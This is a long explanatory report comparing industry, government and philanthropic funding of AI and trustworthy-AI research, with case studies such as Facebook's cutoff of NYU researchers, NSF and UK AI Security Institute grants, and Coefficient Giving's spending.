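The Ad Observatory, a project at NYU's engineering school, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected data about the political ads they saw on Facebook. On 3 August 2021, Facebook announced that it had blocked the researchers from its platform. Wagner and Nix (2021), in *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*, reported that the company had disabled the researchers' personal accounts and the project's apps and pages, and cut off their access to the interface through which Facebook shares data with other services.

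Facebook said it disabled the researchers' accounts because their project had used "unauthorized means" to collect data, according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021). Facebook also linked the decision to its privacy programme under a 2019 consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. This made the decision sound legally required.

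The FTC objected within two days. Levine (2021), the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the suggestion that the decree required Facebook's actions was "inaccurate". The decree allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Levine would have told Facebook so if the company had contacted the agency in advance, as promised. In a letter of 6 August 2021, U.S. senators asked why Facebook had not contacted the agency and which sections of the decree it was relying on.

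By then Facebook had already changed its explanation. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told Wired that the researchers had broken the rules of a privacy programme. He said the decree had required Facebook to write those rules but was not itself the reason for disabling the accounts. *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research* reported both this explanation and lead researcher Laura Edelson's denial of any wrongdoing. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, whose lawyers represented Edelson and her colleague Damon McCoy, highlighted the FTC's concern about Facebook's lack of transparency.

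Facebook had reasons to be strict about outsiders who collected data. In 2018 it admitted that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, might have gained access to data that an academic's app had collected on as many as 87 million users. A company that had been through that scandal would not want to judge case by case which academics to trust. But the Ad Observatory's volunteers had chosen to install the extension, and the FTC, which enforced the privacy decree, wanted this kind of research to continue.

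Facebook cut the researchers off, and its first legal justification was wrong, but the record doesn't establish that it acted to prevent an embarrassing finding. The practical result for the researchers was the same either way. Facebook's terms of service were enough to cut them off without a research contract. Someone who looks for flaws in a commercial AI model through an ordinary account is in much the same position.

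### The 2020 election studies with Meta

A year before it shut out the NYU researchers, Facebook began working with another group of academics on an unusually large set of experiments. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of NYU led the outside team, which studied how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 election. In one experiment, users left a platform for six weeks before the vote. In another, users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, supplied the data and its own researchers' time, in-kind support that no university could have bought.

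The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by Permission*, which *Science* published in 2023 with the first results, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and ethical but did not think the collaboration should be a model for others. The academics were independent because Meta allowed them to be. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them even to learn what data existed.

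The academics stated in their papers that they had taken no money from Meta, had registered their main analyses before seeing the results, and had the final say over what they wrote. These protections are stronger than most standard contract clauses on publication, but Wagner's criticism could still hold. He was concerned that the academics might never have thought of some questions because they couldn't explore the data themselves, and a rule against blocking papers protects only the questions researchers think to ask.

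Other critics examined the statistics. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points to the experiment in which people left Facebook, where votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The p-value, or the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, so they did not count the effect as significant.

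A team needs a stricter significance threshold when it tests more outcomes, and the correction provides one. Without it, a team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes that a platform doesn't affect, using a threshold of 0.05, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* criticizes Meta's researchers for being less strict when they looked for benefits. They used the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05 to show that Facebook increased voter turnout, and a threshold of 0.1 in a study of well-being. Even the corrected result on Trump's votes would have been significant at 0.1. The inconsistency is real, but it is a better argument against Meta's in-house papers than against the election studies, whose researchers had chosen the stricter test in advance.

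The design of the experiments is a more serious limitation. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks has usually used it for years, and any polarisation that built up over that time may not disappear so quickly. Friends and relatives also stay on the platform and pass on what they read there, which the article compares to being a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Such an experiment could find almost no effect on individuals even if the platform had changed politics a good deal. This limitation would apply even if Meta had played no part in the work, but a null result also suited Meta.

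In 2024, another group of researchers argued in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the experiment had not compared the chronological feed with the usual one. The original team replied that its paper had already warned that the results might differ under other conditions. Both points seem correct, but only Meta knew exactly how the algorithm had changed.

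No evidence has emerged that Meta suppressed a result from the project. But the company controlled access, and academics had no power over its decisions to be generous with it in this case and harsh at NYU.

### Novartis and a Berkeley department

The most fully evaluated of the disputed agreements is from plant science. In November 1998, a research arm of the Swiss company Novartis agreed to give Berkeley's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years, about a third of the department's research budget. In return, the company got the first right to negotiate licences for roughly a third of the department's discoveries, including some partly funded by public grants. It also held two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the money. Professors who signed confidentiality agreements gained access to the company's genetic data, which many of them valued as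 much as the money.

Companies had funded individual professors for decades, but Novartis was funding almost an entire department at a public university. Opponents feared that the company would steer research towards its own products and that secrecy would spread through the department. They also asked who would be left to give the public disinterested advice about genetically modified crops. Supporters replied that Novartis held only a minority of seats on the committee and that professors could propose whatever they liked. A 2002 review by Berkeley's own administration found that the feared harms had not occurred.

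The university's Academic Senate also wanted an outside opinion, which Lawrence Busch and colleagues at Michigan State University published in 2004, after the agreement had ended. They found that neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes had come true. The department gained money, which was particularly useful for graduate students, and they saw little sign that Novartis had redirected the department's research. The company obtained few valuable rights to discoveries.

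Busch and colleagues nevertheless advised Berkeley to avoid agreements that involve whole departments. Most of the damage they described was to relations within the university and to its standing as an impartial source of advice. Their most serious finding was that the agreement had played a part in the tenure case of Ignacio Chapela, a biologist in another department who had publicly opposed it. Berkeley refused Chapela tenure in 2003, and Busch and colleagues did not decide whether the refusal was justified. The university granted him tenure in 2005.

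If they were right, the agreement did its clearest harm to someone who had received none of the money. A study comparing papers from funded and unfunded professors would have missed this harm. Evaluators of joint labs could therefore interview critics elsewhere in the university, as well as the people the lab supports.

The comparison with AI has limits. A sponsor of trustworthy AI research may be paying researchers to tell the public whether its products are safe, which Novartis did not need the department to do. However, an AI professor today has more possible sponsors than a plant biologist had in 1998.

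### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Form of support | Main power of the company | Suppressed result on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and TUM | Gift, by the university's description | To stop paying and, reportedly, to approve a new director | None |
| Huawei and Berkeley | Grants for research projects | To offer or withhold further grants | None |
| Facebook and NYU | None | To close accounts and cut off data | None, though Facebook disrupted the work |
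| Meta election studies | In-kind support | To decide what data the academics could use | None |
| Novartis and Berkeley | Sponsored research agreement with a department | To vote on projects and negotiate first for licences | None |

The conflicts at NYU and in the election studies centered on control of access. Novartis had a formal say over the agenda, though the evaluators found little sign that it had used this to change the research. Huawei's grants to Berkeley come closest to a mere appearance of conflict, at least for the research itself. The Munich case is somewhere in between, because Facebook reportedly had real powers over the institute, but nobody has shown that it used them.

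The strongest allegations of suppression concern research inside companies. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children and deleted or edited some of the evidence. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* (2026), Anneke Buffone, who studied addiction and the protection of young people at Meta, described how hard it became to ask critical questions after an earlier leak in 2021. Buffone is testifying against Meta in court, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

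Such allegations understandably come from employees, because a company can order its own staff to drop a study and normally binds them with confidentiality agreements. A professor with a right to publish is much harder to silence. Joint labs put company scientists and university professors on the same project, but none of the five cases shows what happens when they disagree about whether to publish.

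### Why known cases cannot give a rate

It is not possible to calculate how often sponsors misuse their position, because neither the number of agreements nor the number of abuses is available. When members of the Bundestag asked in 2019 about other company-funded AI research at universities, the federal government replied that it had no systematic overview. There is no such overview of joint labs either, and most of them publish neither their contracts nor a list of rejected projects.

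The number of abuses is even harder to estimate, because the share that becomes public is unknown. Suppose reporters have uncovered abuses in ten of 1,000 agreements. Those ten cases are equally consistent with a total of 20 abuses (2%), if half become public, and a total of 200 (20%), if only one in 20 does.

Known cases are also unrepresentative. People were bound to notice when Facebook disabled a group of researchers' accounts, and reporters pay far more attention to Facebook than to a maker of factory software. An experiment that a company runs and decides not to publish leaves no public trace. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a paper by Facebook employees on a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech. The company had presumably tried other measures over the years, but according to the article, there was no known published study of one that had failed.

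Press coverage can also overstate the harm, because a case can become famous for its unpopular sponsor even when the research is sound. Anyone judging the Berkeley–Novartis partnership by the number of press reports in 1999 would have expected a much worse outcome than the evaluators found five years later.

A defensible estimate would have to start from a random sample of agreements, including those nobody has complained about. Investigators would read each contract and confidentially interview both the researchers and unsuccessful funding applicants. Busch and colleagues did something like this for one agreement, at the university's invitation. Universities could invite the same scrutiny of their AI joint labs, and public universities might have to release many of the contracts anyway.

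## Government grants and labs co-funded by government and companies

Government funders publish much more about their grants than companies do about joint labs. They usually publish the call for proposals, the conditions and the names of the winners, so a reader can trace a grant for trustworthy AI research nearly from beginning to end. But governments have their own interests, and several of their programmes rely on company money.

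### An American grant from call to report

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on AI systems for which developers could give rigorous evidence of safety. Under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a team could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if it also ran experiments on a real system. NSF planned about nine awards a year for two years, at $10 million a year. The foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped fund the program.

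NSF made some of its most important choices when it wrote the call for proposals. The MIT professor who wants to test language models on misspelled questions would have had a reasonable chance of funding, because NSF counted robustness as a form of safety. The professor would not have needed a company partner, but would have had to propose more than a simple count of wrong answers, because NSF wanted methods for establishing how safe a system is.

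NSF's call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so it would not have funded the student who found strings of odd characters that defeat a model's safety rules. NSF's separate cybersecurity programme might have funded the project. A government call can rule out a question as completely as an IBM researcher who declines to join a project, but the call's exclusions are public.

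An NSF programme officer usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid. The reviewers only advise; the programme officer makes a recommendation, and a division director decides. Every applicant receives the full text of the reviews without the reviewers' names.

NSF tries to decide on proposals within six months of the deadline. For the first round, that meant late November 2023, nine months after the call opened. The MIT–IBM lab allowed three and a half months between opening its 2026 call and announcing its decisions. But an NSF award lasts three or four years, long enough for most of a doctorate, while one from the MIT–IBM lab lasts one year.

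Grant recipients must report to NSF every year. Within 120 days of the end of the grant, they must also submit a final report and a short summary of the results for the public, which NSF posts unedited. If a report is late, NSF delays their next payment and their pending proposals. Recipients must name the grant in their papers, which makes it easier to count papers by funder. The call did not give NSF or the foundations a right to read papers before publication.

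NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. Cooper (2024) reported that the money went to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. The total is close to the budget for one of the two planned years, so the programme may have spent more altogether. Two of the first grants involved researchers at Penn, where AWS also supports doctoral students. Mallon (2023) reports in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that one went to Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, who study how to combine designing a system before use with adapting it during use.

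Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of what these projects produced. It may be too early, since a four-year grant that began in late 2023 runs until late 2027, and the public reports come after that.

NSF also pays for research units that resemble joint labs but have no company partner. In 2023 it announced $20 million for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). The University of Maryland leads the institute, which also involves George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, shares the cost. TRAILS received about as much as NSF planned to spend on the whole safety programme. Such an institute gives its researchers more continuity than separate project grants, but leaves less money for outsiders with different ideas.

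### The UK AI Security Institute's grants

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government and pays for outside research. Its first grants, of up to £200,000 each, went to 20 projects on what happens when AI spreads through systems such as healthcare and energy. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, put the total at about £4 million.

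The institute's much larger Alignment Project began in July 2025. It funds research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the £27 million available were all spent on these projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

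At most 7.5% of applicants to the institute succeeded, compared with up to 38% at the MIT–IBM lab and about 20% across NSF around 2021. Anyone with a university post could apply to the institute by writing a few pages, without first finding a partner, so these rates don't show which funder is the most open.

The selection was fast, and most applicants received little independent review. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set deadlines of 10 September for applications and 18 September for the shortlist. The institute's own staff judged this stage and rejected about seven in eight applicants without individual feedback. Staff then spent about three weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal. They could not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, which was sensible because they might have favoured projects they had helped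 to design.

The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. It would pay doctoral students for work on a project but not for a whole doctorate. A government grant can therefore be even shorter than the one-year awards at the MIT–IBM lab.

The government also keeps considerable power over a project once it has started. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), publishes a model agreement for grants it funds itself. Under this agreement, DSIT reviews the project every month and can change its scope or budget with reasonable notice, while the researchers may not change the work. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), and DSIT would not need a scientific reason to do so. Critics would probably object if a company reserved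 the right to change a university project in this way.

The researchers own what they produce, and DSIT gets a free licence to use it and to let others use it. Whether the researchers can publish it is less clear. The model agreement's definition of confidential information includes information that the parties develop during the project, and the University of Texas tells its negotiators to look out for clauses like this. The clause probably wouldn't prevent publication, because the researchers only have to protect confidential information that belongs to DSIT, and DSIT accepts publishing results as a proper use of a research grant, but an explicit right to publish would remove the doubt.

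When applicants asked whether their papers would need approval, the AI Security Institute replied that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. Michigan gives its researchers a stronger promise under an ordinary contract with a company.

The Alignment Project is co-funded by government and companies, and researchers funded by one of the partners may sign a separate agreement with different terms. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a government press release, put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS also contributed, but neither the press release nor the institute's own announcement gave their amounts. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".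 Applicants who want to test OpenAI's assumptions have good reason to ask which partner would fund them.

Conflicts of interest can also involve non-profits. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. The institute planned to consider conflicts from the first stage, and there is no evidence that Bengio influenced the award. But the institute did not name the reviewers when it announced the winners, so outsiders have to trust that it handled conflicts properly.

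### Fairness research with Amazon's money

NSF ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each intended to give about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), and NSF's Henry Kautz confirmed that NSF alone chose the grant winners. The programme drew criticism from the start, with AIwire (2019) reporting fears that Amazon, Facebook and Google were gaining undue influence over standards for fair and transparent AI.

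The rules supported what Kautz said. In the call for the third round, NSF (2021) barred Amazon from taking part in the review, watching it or receiving the proposals. Amazon got only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category. By contrast, the foundations that helped pay for the safety programme could observe its review and read unsigned reviews.

Amazon's rights began after NSF had chosen the winners. Each winner received an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon. The company could ask for progress reports in its own format, hold meetings and visit the researchers, but it could not see their reports to NSF. Amazon's scientists could advise a project if the researchers asked, but could not direct it.

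Amazon's most valuable right was a free, worldwide licence to every invention from the research, which it could pass on to others. Suppose a winner invented a tool that detects bias in speech recognition. Amazon, which paid for about half the programme, could sell the tool without negotiating another licence. Under Michigan's terms, even a sponsor that paid for the whole project would have to negotiate one. Amazon's licence was not exclusive, so the company couldn't shut out competitors. But the licence did prevent the university from offering anyone else exclusive rights, which might have been worth more than an ordinary licence.

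Researchers also had to release their code under licences such as BSD or Apache, which let a company put the code into a closed-source product. NSF and Amazon generally ruled out the GNU General Public License, which makes anyone who distributes a modified version share its source code. These terms suited Amazon, its competitors and its critics equally well.

The publication terms were better than those of most sponsored research agreements. Researchers had to publish their results promptly, and could delay releasing data or software that described an invention only long enough to file for a patent. Amazon had no right to review manuscripts. Researchers were not to give Amazon anything they did not intend to make public, so the company would have had little basis for claiming later that their results were confidential.

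This independence limited what researchers could get from Amazon. The company offered to point them towards its publicly available software and computing services, but promised no private data or access to the internals of its models. A project that needed either would have been better off in a joint lab.

Amazon's influence on the topics is harder to judge. Nextgov described NSF and Amazon as steering the programme together, and NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* lists companies' ability to apply the results quickly as one benefit. But the topics were broad and included statistical methods for detecting bias in systems already in use, which an auditor of Amazon's products could have proposed. Amazon Science reported that NSF selected 13 proposals in 2022. A list of which companies' systems the projects tested would be good evidence of whether Amazon's involvement discouraged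 auditors, but nobody seems to have compiled one.

### The Dutch ROBUST programme

In the Dutch ROBUST programme, companies help plan, test and fund the research. The University of Amsterdam leads the programme, which is part of the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network of labs that universities run with companies and public bodies. ROBUST labs with a company partner are therefore similar to industry–university joint labs, but they also receive public money.

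ROBUST planned to set up 17 new labs and recruit 170 doctoral students over ten years, according to AIhub's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding* (2023). It was to recruit 85 of the students in 2023 and the other 85 five years later. The partners were 17 universities and other research institutions, 19 companies and 15 civil-society organisations.

The budget was €87.3 million. The Dutch Research Council supplied €25 million and the economics ministry €7.5 million, together about 37%. The remaining €54.8 million was left to companies, research institutions and other partners, but AIhub gave no further breakdown, so the companies' share is unclear. The total was initially higher, at over €95 million in the University of Amsterdam's *UvA-led consortium wins NWO support for long-term programme on trustworthy AI* (2021).

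Divided equally, ROBUST's budget would give each lab about €5.1 million over ten years, or roughly €500,000 a year. That could support five doctoral students at a time, but it is far below the $24 million a year that IBM pledged to its first lab at MIT. ROBUST spreads its money over many institutions and companies, so the programme depends less on any one of them, though an individual lab may still depend heavily on its own partner.

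According to ICAI's *LTP Robust*, the partners design each lab's research agenda together. The researchers test their findings in a company's setting and are expected to publish openly. Public descriptions don't specify whether a company can reject a project or how long it may delay a paper.

One of the labs, AI4MRI at Leiden, studies how to produce good medical scans when patients move slightly. Leiden University (2023) announced that a group from its governance faculty would also use the lab to explore how the technology affects the workplace. A scanner manufacturer might never have thought to pay for that, so the study is a small point in favour of mixed funding.

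The programme's definition of trustworthy AI covers accuracy, explainability, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. It does not include fairness, though ROBUST also aims to support the United Nations' development goals, which include reducing inequality. Almost any careful work on medical scans would fit this definition. As with the MIT–IBM lab, probably only part of the total budget funds research that looks for faults in AI systems.

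Little public evidence of ROBUST's results was available by late 2026. ICAI introduced its 58th lab in February 2026, compared with the 46 labs it expected when ROBUST began, but that count covers the whole network, not just ROBUST. ICAI does not seem to have published how many students ROBUST has hired or how many papers it has produced. A Dutch doctorate usually takes about four years, so most students who started in 2023 would finish in 2027 or later. The second group should not start until about 2028.

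The research council seems to have made its main decision when it chose the consortium, and the partners then decided what each lab would research. At NSF, outside experts review every project. A Dutch researcher who wanted to test a partner's product would probably need that partner's cooperation, even though taxpayers helped pay for the research.

| Programme | Who chooses the research | What companies receive | Length of support |
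|---|---|---|---|
| NSF safety programme | NSF, after outside review | Nothing | Up to three or four years |
| NSF fairness programme | NSF, after outside review | Reports and a free licence to inventions | Up to three years |
| UK Alignment Project | Institute staff shortlist; a panel recommends and a board decides | Depends on the agreement | Usually four to 24 months |
| ROBUST | Research council chose the consortium; partners plan each lab's work | A share in planning the research | Ten years for the programme |
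| MIT–IBM lab | MIT and IBM together | A share in choosing projects | Up to one year per award |

### Is public money more independent?

Public money is more independent of companies. NSF does not sell language models, so its programme officers have no reason to worry about a paper that embarrasses IBM. But governments usually want people to use AI, which affects the research they ask for. NSF described the aim of its fairness programme as trustworthy systems that are "readily accepted and deployed". When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI. Both funders hoped for better systems rather than fewer of them, though a researcher who suspects that banks shouldn't use AI to judge loan applications at all could still apply to either programme.

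Priorities can also change suddenly. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported that the new name was meant to emphasise security, and that the institute's next grants, totalling £5 million, were to protect critical industries, prevent misuse and promote adoption. The institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two research questions for the Alignment Project. Both concern AI systems that might take actions dangerous to collective security, so a study of racial bias in housing credit would be hard to fit under either.

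Safety research continued after the change of name, with the Alignment Project, which is several times larger than the institute's earlier schemes. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that another government agency, ARIA, had already committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. British priorities in these years benefited alignment researchers but probably not fairness researchers.

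Even researchers who have won funding can't rely on another round. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute promised that applications would reopen that summer. By August, the institute said on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A team that had taken a six-month award hoping to apply again would have had to find other funding.

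The American changes were harsher. In April 2025, NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' free speech. That spring it ended more than a thousand grants, many connected with misinformation or with diversity, equity and inclusion. In its 2021 call on fairness in AI, NSF had encouraged applications from institutions that serve under-represented groups and asked for research on inclusivity and social bias. Researchers who followed that advice may have described their work in terms that counted against grants in 2025. It is unclear whether NSF cancelled any of the fairness awards, most of which would have been near their end.

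The White House also proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided $8.75 billion in January 2026, but for months universities had to decide how many doctoral students to admit without knowing the outcome. Because the federal government pays for most academic computer science, it can do more damage to the field by changing its funding plans than any single company can.

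Military funders are more interested in attacks on their systems than in whether a lender treats applicants fairly. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, announced a programme on protecting machine learning from deliberate deception. The student with the odd characters might have found support there that NSF's safety programme would not have given. American defence contracts normally require approval before researchers release information, with an exception for fundamental research, so a professor should check which kind of contract is on offer.

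Defenders of public funding point to peer review, open calls and public records. Peer review makes it difficult for an official to reward a weak project or reject a strong one without leaving evidence. But it protects researchers mainly before a grant is awarded. The grants that NSF ended in 2025 had already passed peer review.

Open calls have an advantage over joint labs because researchers can apply without first persuading someone at a company, but they don't help anyone whose subject the call leaves out. The best protection against this may be having several public funders with different interests. A researcher excluded from NSF's safety programme could try DARPA or the British institute, which accepts applicants from abroad.

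Public records seem the strongest of the three defences, although they have gaps. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, NSF's public award records show only its own part of each budget, so they omit all of Amazon's money. In Britain, DSIT may publish its grant agreements but decides for itself what the freedom of information law lets it withhold. Even with these gaps, public records are much better than the secrecy over Facebook's agreement in Munich.

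Public records also make political interference easier to see. When NSF ended grants in 2025, volunteers used its award records and researchers' reports to compile a list of the cancelled projects, which anyone could check for patterns in their subjects. Some researchers sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ordered NSF to restore grants it had suspended at the University of California, Los Angeles. If a company quietly declined to renew projects critical of it, outsiders would have no such list, and the researchers would have little basis for a lawsuit.

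## Philanthropic grants

Foundations don't sell products or answer to ministers, so they can fund research that companies avoid and governments haven't yet taken up. They also give AI safety far more money than the public programmes described so far. But around 70% of what they gave in 2025 came through one organisation, and several of the biggest donors have invested their own money in AI companies.

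Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes grants and advises donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple work closely with Coefficient instead.

### How foundation money reaches academics

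In an open call, a foundation publishes a list of topics and any eligible researcher can apply. The funder or its contacts initiate an invited grant. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also funds academics, has considered only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to assess more. Its *Grantmaking* page lists a project by Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than people. The money for the project came from a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, so an academic can depend on Open Philanthropy without applying to it.

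Fellowships support a person rather than a project. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, is offering up to three $160,000 fellowships for 2027, with trustworthy AI among the priority fields. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the scheme.

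An endowed centre depends least on the donor's continuing goodwill, because the university invests the gift and spends only part of the return. A $20 million endowment that pays out 4% a year would provide $800,000 annually for as long as the investments held up. Coefficient has offered new professors smaller sums to start a lab.

### A call for proposals in 2025

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 topics. Staff marked eight as favourites, including new ways to make AI agents do things their developers had tried to prevent. They warned that three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people, would be held to a high standard.

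The student who found the strings of odd characters could have applied under the first favourite if the strings made an AI agent competently pursue a forbidden goal. Coefficient was especially interested in inputs that might occur in ordinary use, so the MIT professor's misspelled questions would have been a better fit. But the professor would have had to look for misspellings that caused forbidden behaviour, not just wrong answers. Neither researcher needed a company partner. A study of racial bias in housing credit would have fitted none of the 21 topics, though Coefficient expected to fund some work outside the list.

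Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and Coefficient aimed to reply within two weeks. It then invited some of them to submit a full proposal and tried to decide within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and most single projects would last between six months and two years.

The money could pay for cloud computing or the use of commercial models, and graduate students could apply for funding for computing only. Unlike one sponsor's credits, the money would have covered all five companies' models in the professor's comparison.

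Coefficient limited overheads, the university's charge for buildings and administration, to 10% of direct costs. On a project with $500,000 in direct costs, the university would get $50,000 for overheads. A federal grant at a 55% overhead rate, which is not unusual, would bring it $275,000. The MIT–IBM lab pays MIT's full overheads, so a university's administrators may prefer the company's money even if the professor prefers the foundation's. Coefficient offered to treat some grants as gifts at universities that waive overheads on gifts.

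The call neither required researchers to publish nor gave Coefficient a right to review their manuscripts, though a grant agreement could add such terms. Many company contracts, by contrast, include a 30-day review. Without a duty to publish, a researcher could leave a disappointing result unreported. NSF's fairness programme with Amazon did require prompt publication.

Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical safety in 2025, more than three times the $46 million it gave in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The money went to over 200 projects and groups, which received at most about $785,000 each on average. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the call for proposals contributed to the increase, but he did not separate its awards from other grants or give the number of applicants. Its success rate therefore can't be compared with the 38% at the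 MIT–IBM lab or the 7.5% at the UK's Alignment Project.

Schmidt Sciences offered more computing support in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI. Applicants could request time on the foundation's own machines, credits for leading commercial models and help from its software engineers. Awards were to last one to three years, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Staff and outside reviewers were to assess the proposals. The foundation promised decisions in summer 2026, but Manifund found that it had announced no winners by 1 November. A professor who hoped to use a grant to hire a doctoral student for the autumn would have had to find the money elsewhere or wait a year.

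### How much foundations spend

The best public estimate comes from Manifund, a funding platform that also appears in its own list. The totals below are sums of its figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
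| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Eight others | $32 million | $238 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

On these figures, Coefficient's share was 72% in 2025 and would be 54% in 2026. The 2025 share depends somewhat on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that money lowers the share to 67%. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training people for the field, which gives a share of 69%.

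The totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total includes other causes. About $29 million of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The 2026 column is mostly plans and promises, some covering several years. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

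Coefficient's share also understates the importance of its main donor, Moskovitz. He is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and has contributed to Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme in which part-time evaluators recommend grants.

Much of this money goes to independent organisations rather than universities. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, and its staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. Together these come to nearly $300 million, more than IBM pledged to MIT over ten years. Manifund's totals don't show how much academics receive.

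### Topics, results and renewal

Coefficient's staff choose the topics. They acknowledged that the 21 topics in the 2025 call were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". They can also change a project after a researcher proposes it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient grantmaker, describes "creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". An IBM scientist might reshape an MIT proposal in a similar way, though probably for different reasons.

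By September 2026, a typical Coefficient grant needed approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to help set up an institute, while NSF's outside review takes about six months. Coefficient's method suits a fast-moving field and lets an enthusiast back an unfashionable idea, but it leaves fewer people to notice a possible mistake or conflict of interest.

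A foundation has less reason than a company to hide a product's flaws, but its donors may still worry about their reputations. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) reports Habryka's argument that Moskovitz's concern about his reputation had constrained Open Philanthropy since about 2023. Habryka runs Lightcone and now also runs a competing grant scheme, so his account is not neutral. Coefficient itself acknowledges that Good Ventures turns down some opportunities its staff consider outstanding.

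The clearest recent example of a funder reacting to a researcher's statements is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in October 2026 withdrew a grant recommendation days after announcing it. The fund called the recipient's public statements "objectionable" and contrary to its values. The dispute did not concern a research finding, but a researcher hoping for money from the same donors might become more careful in public.

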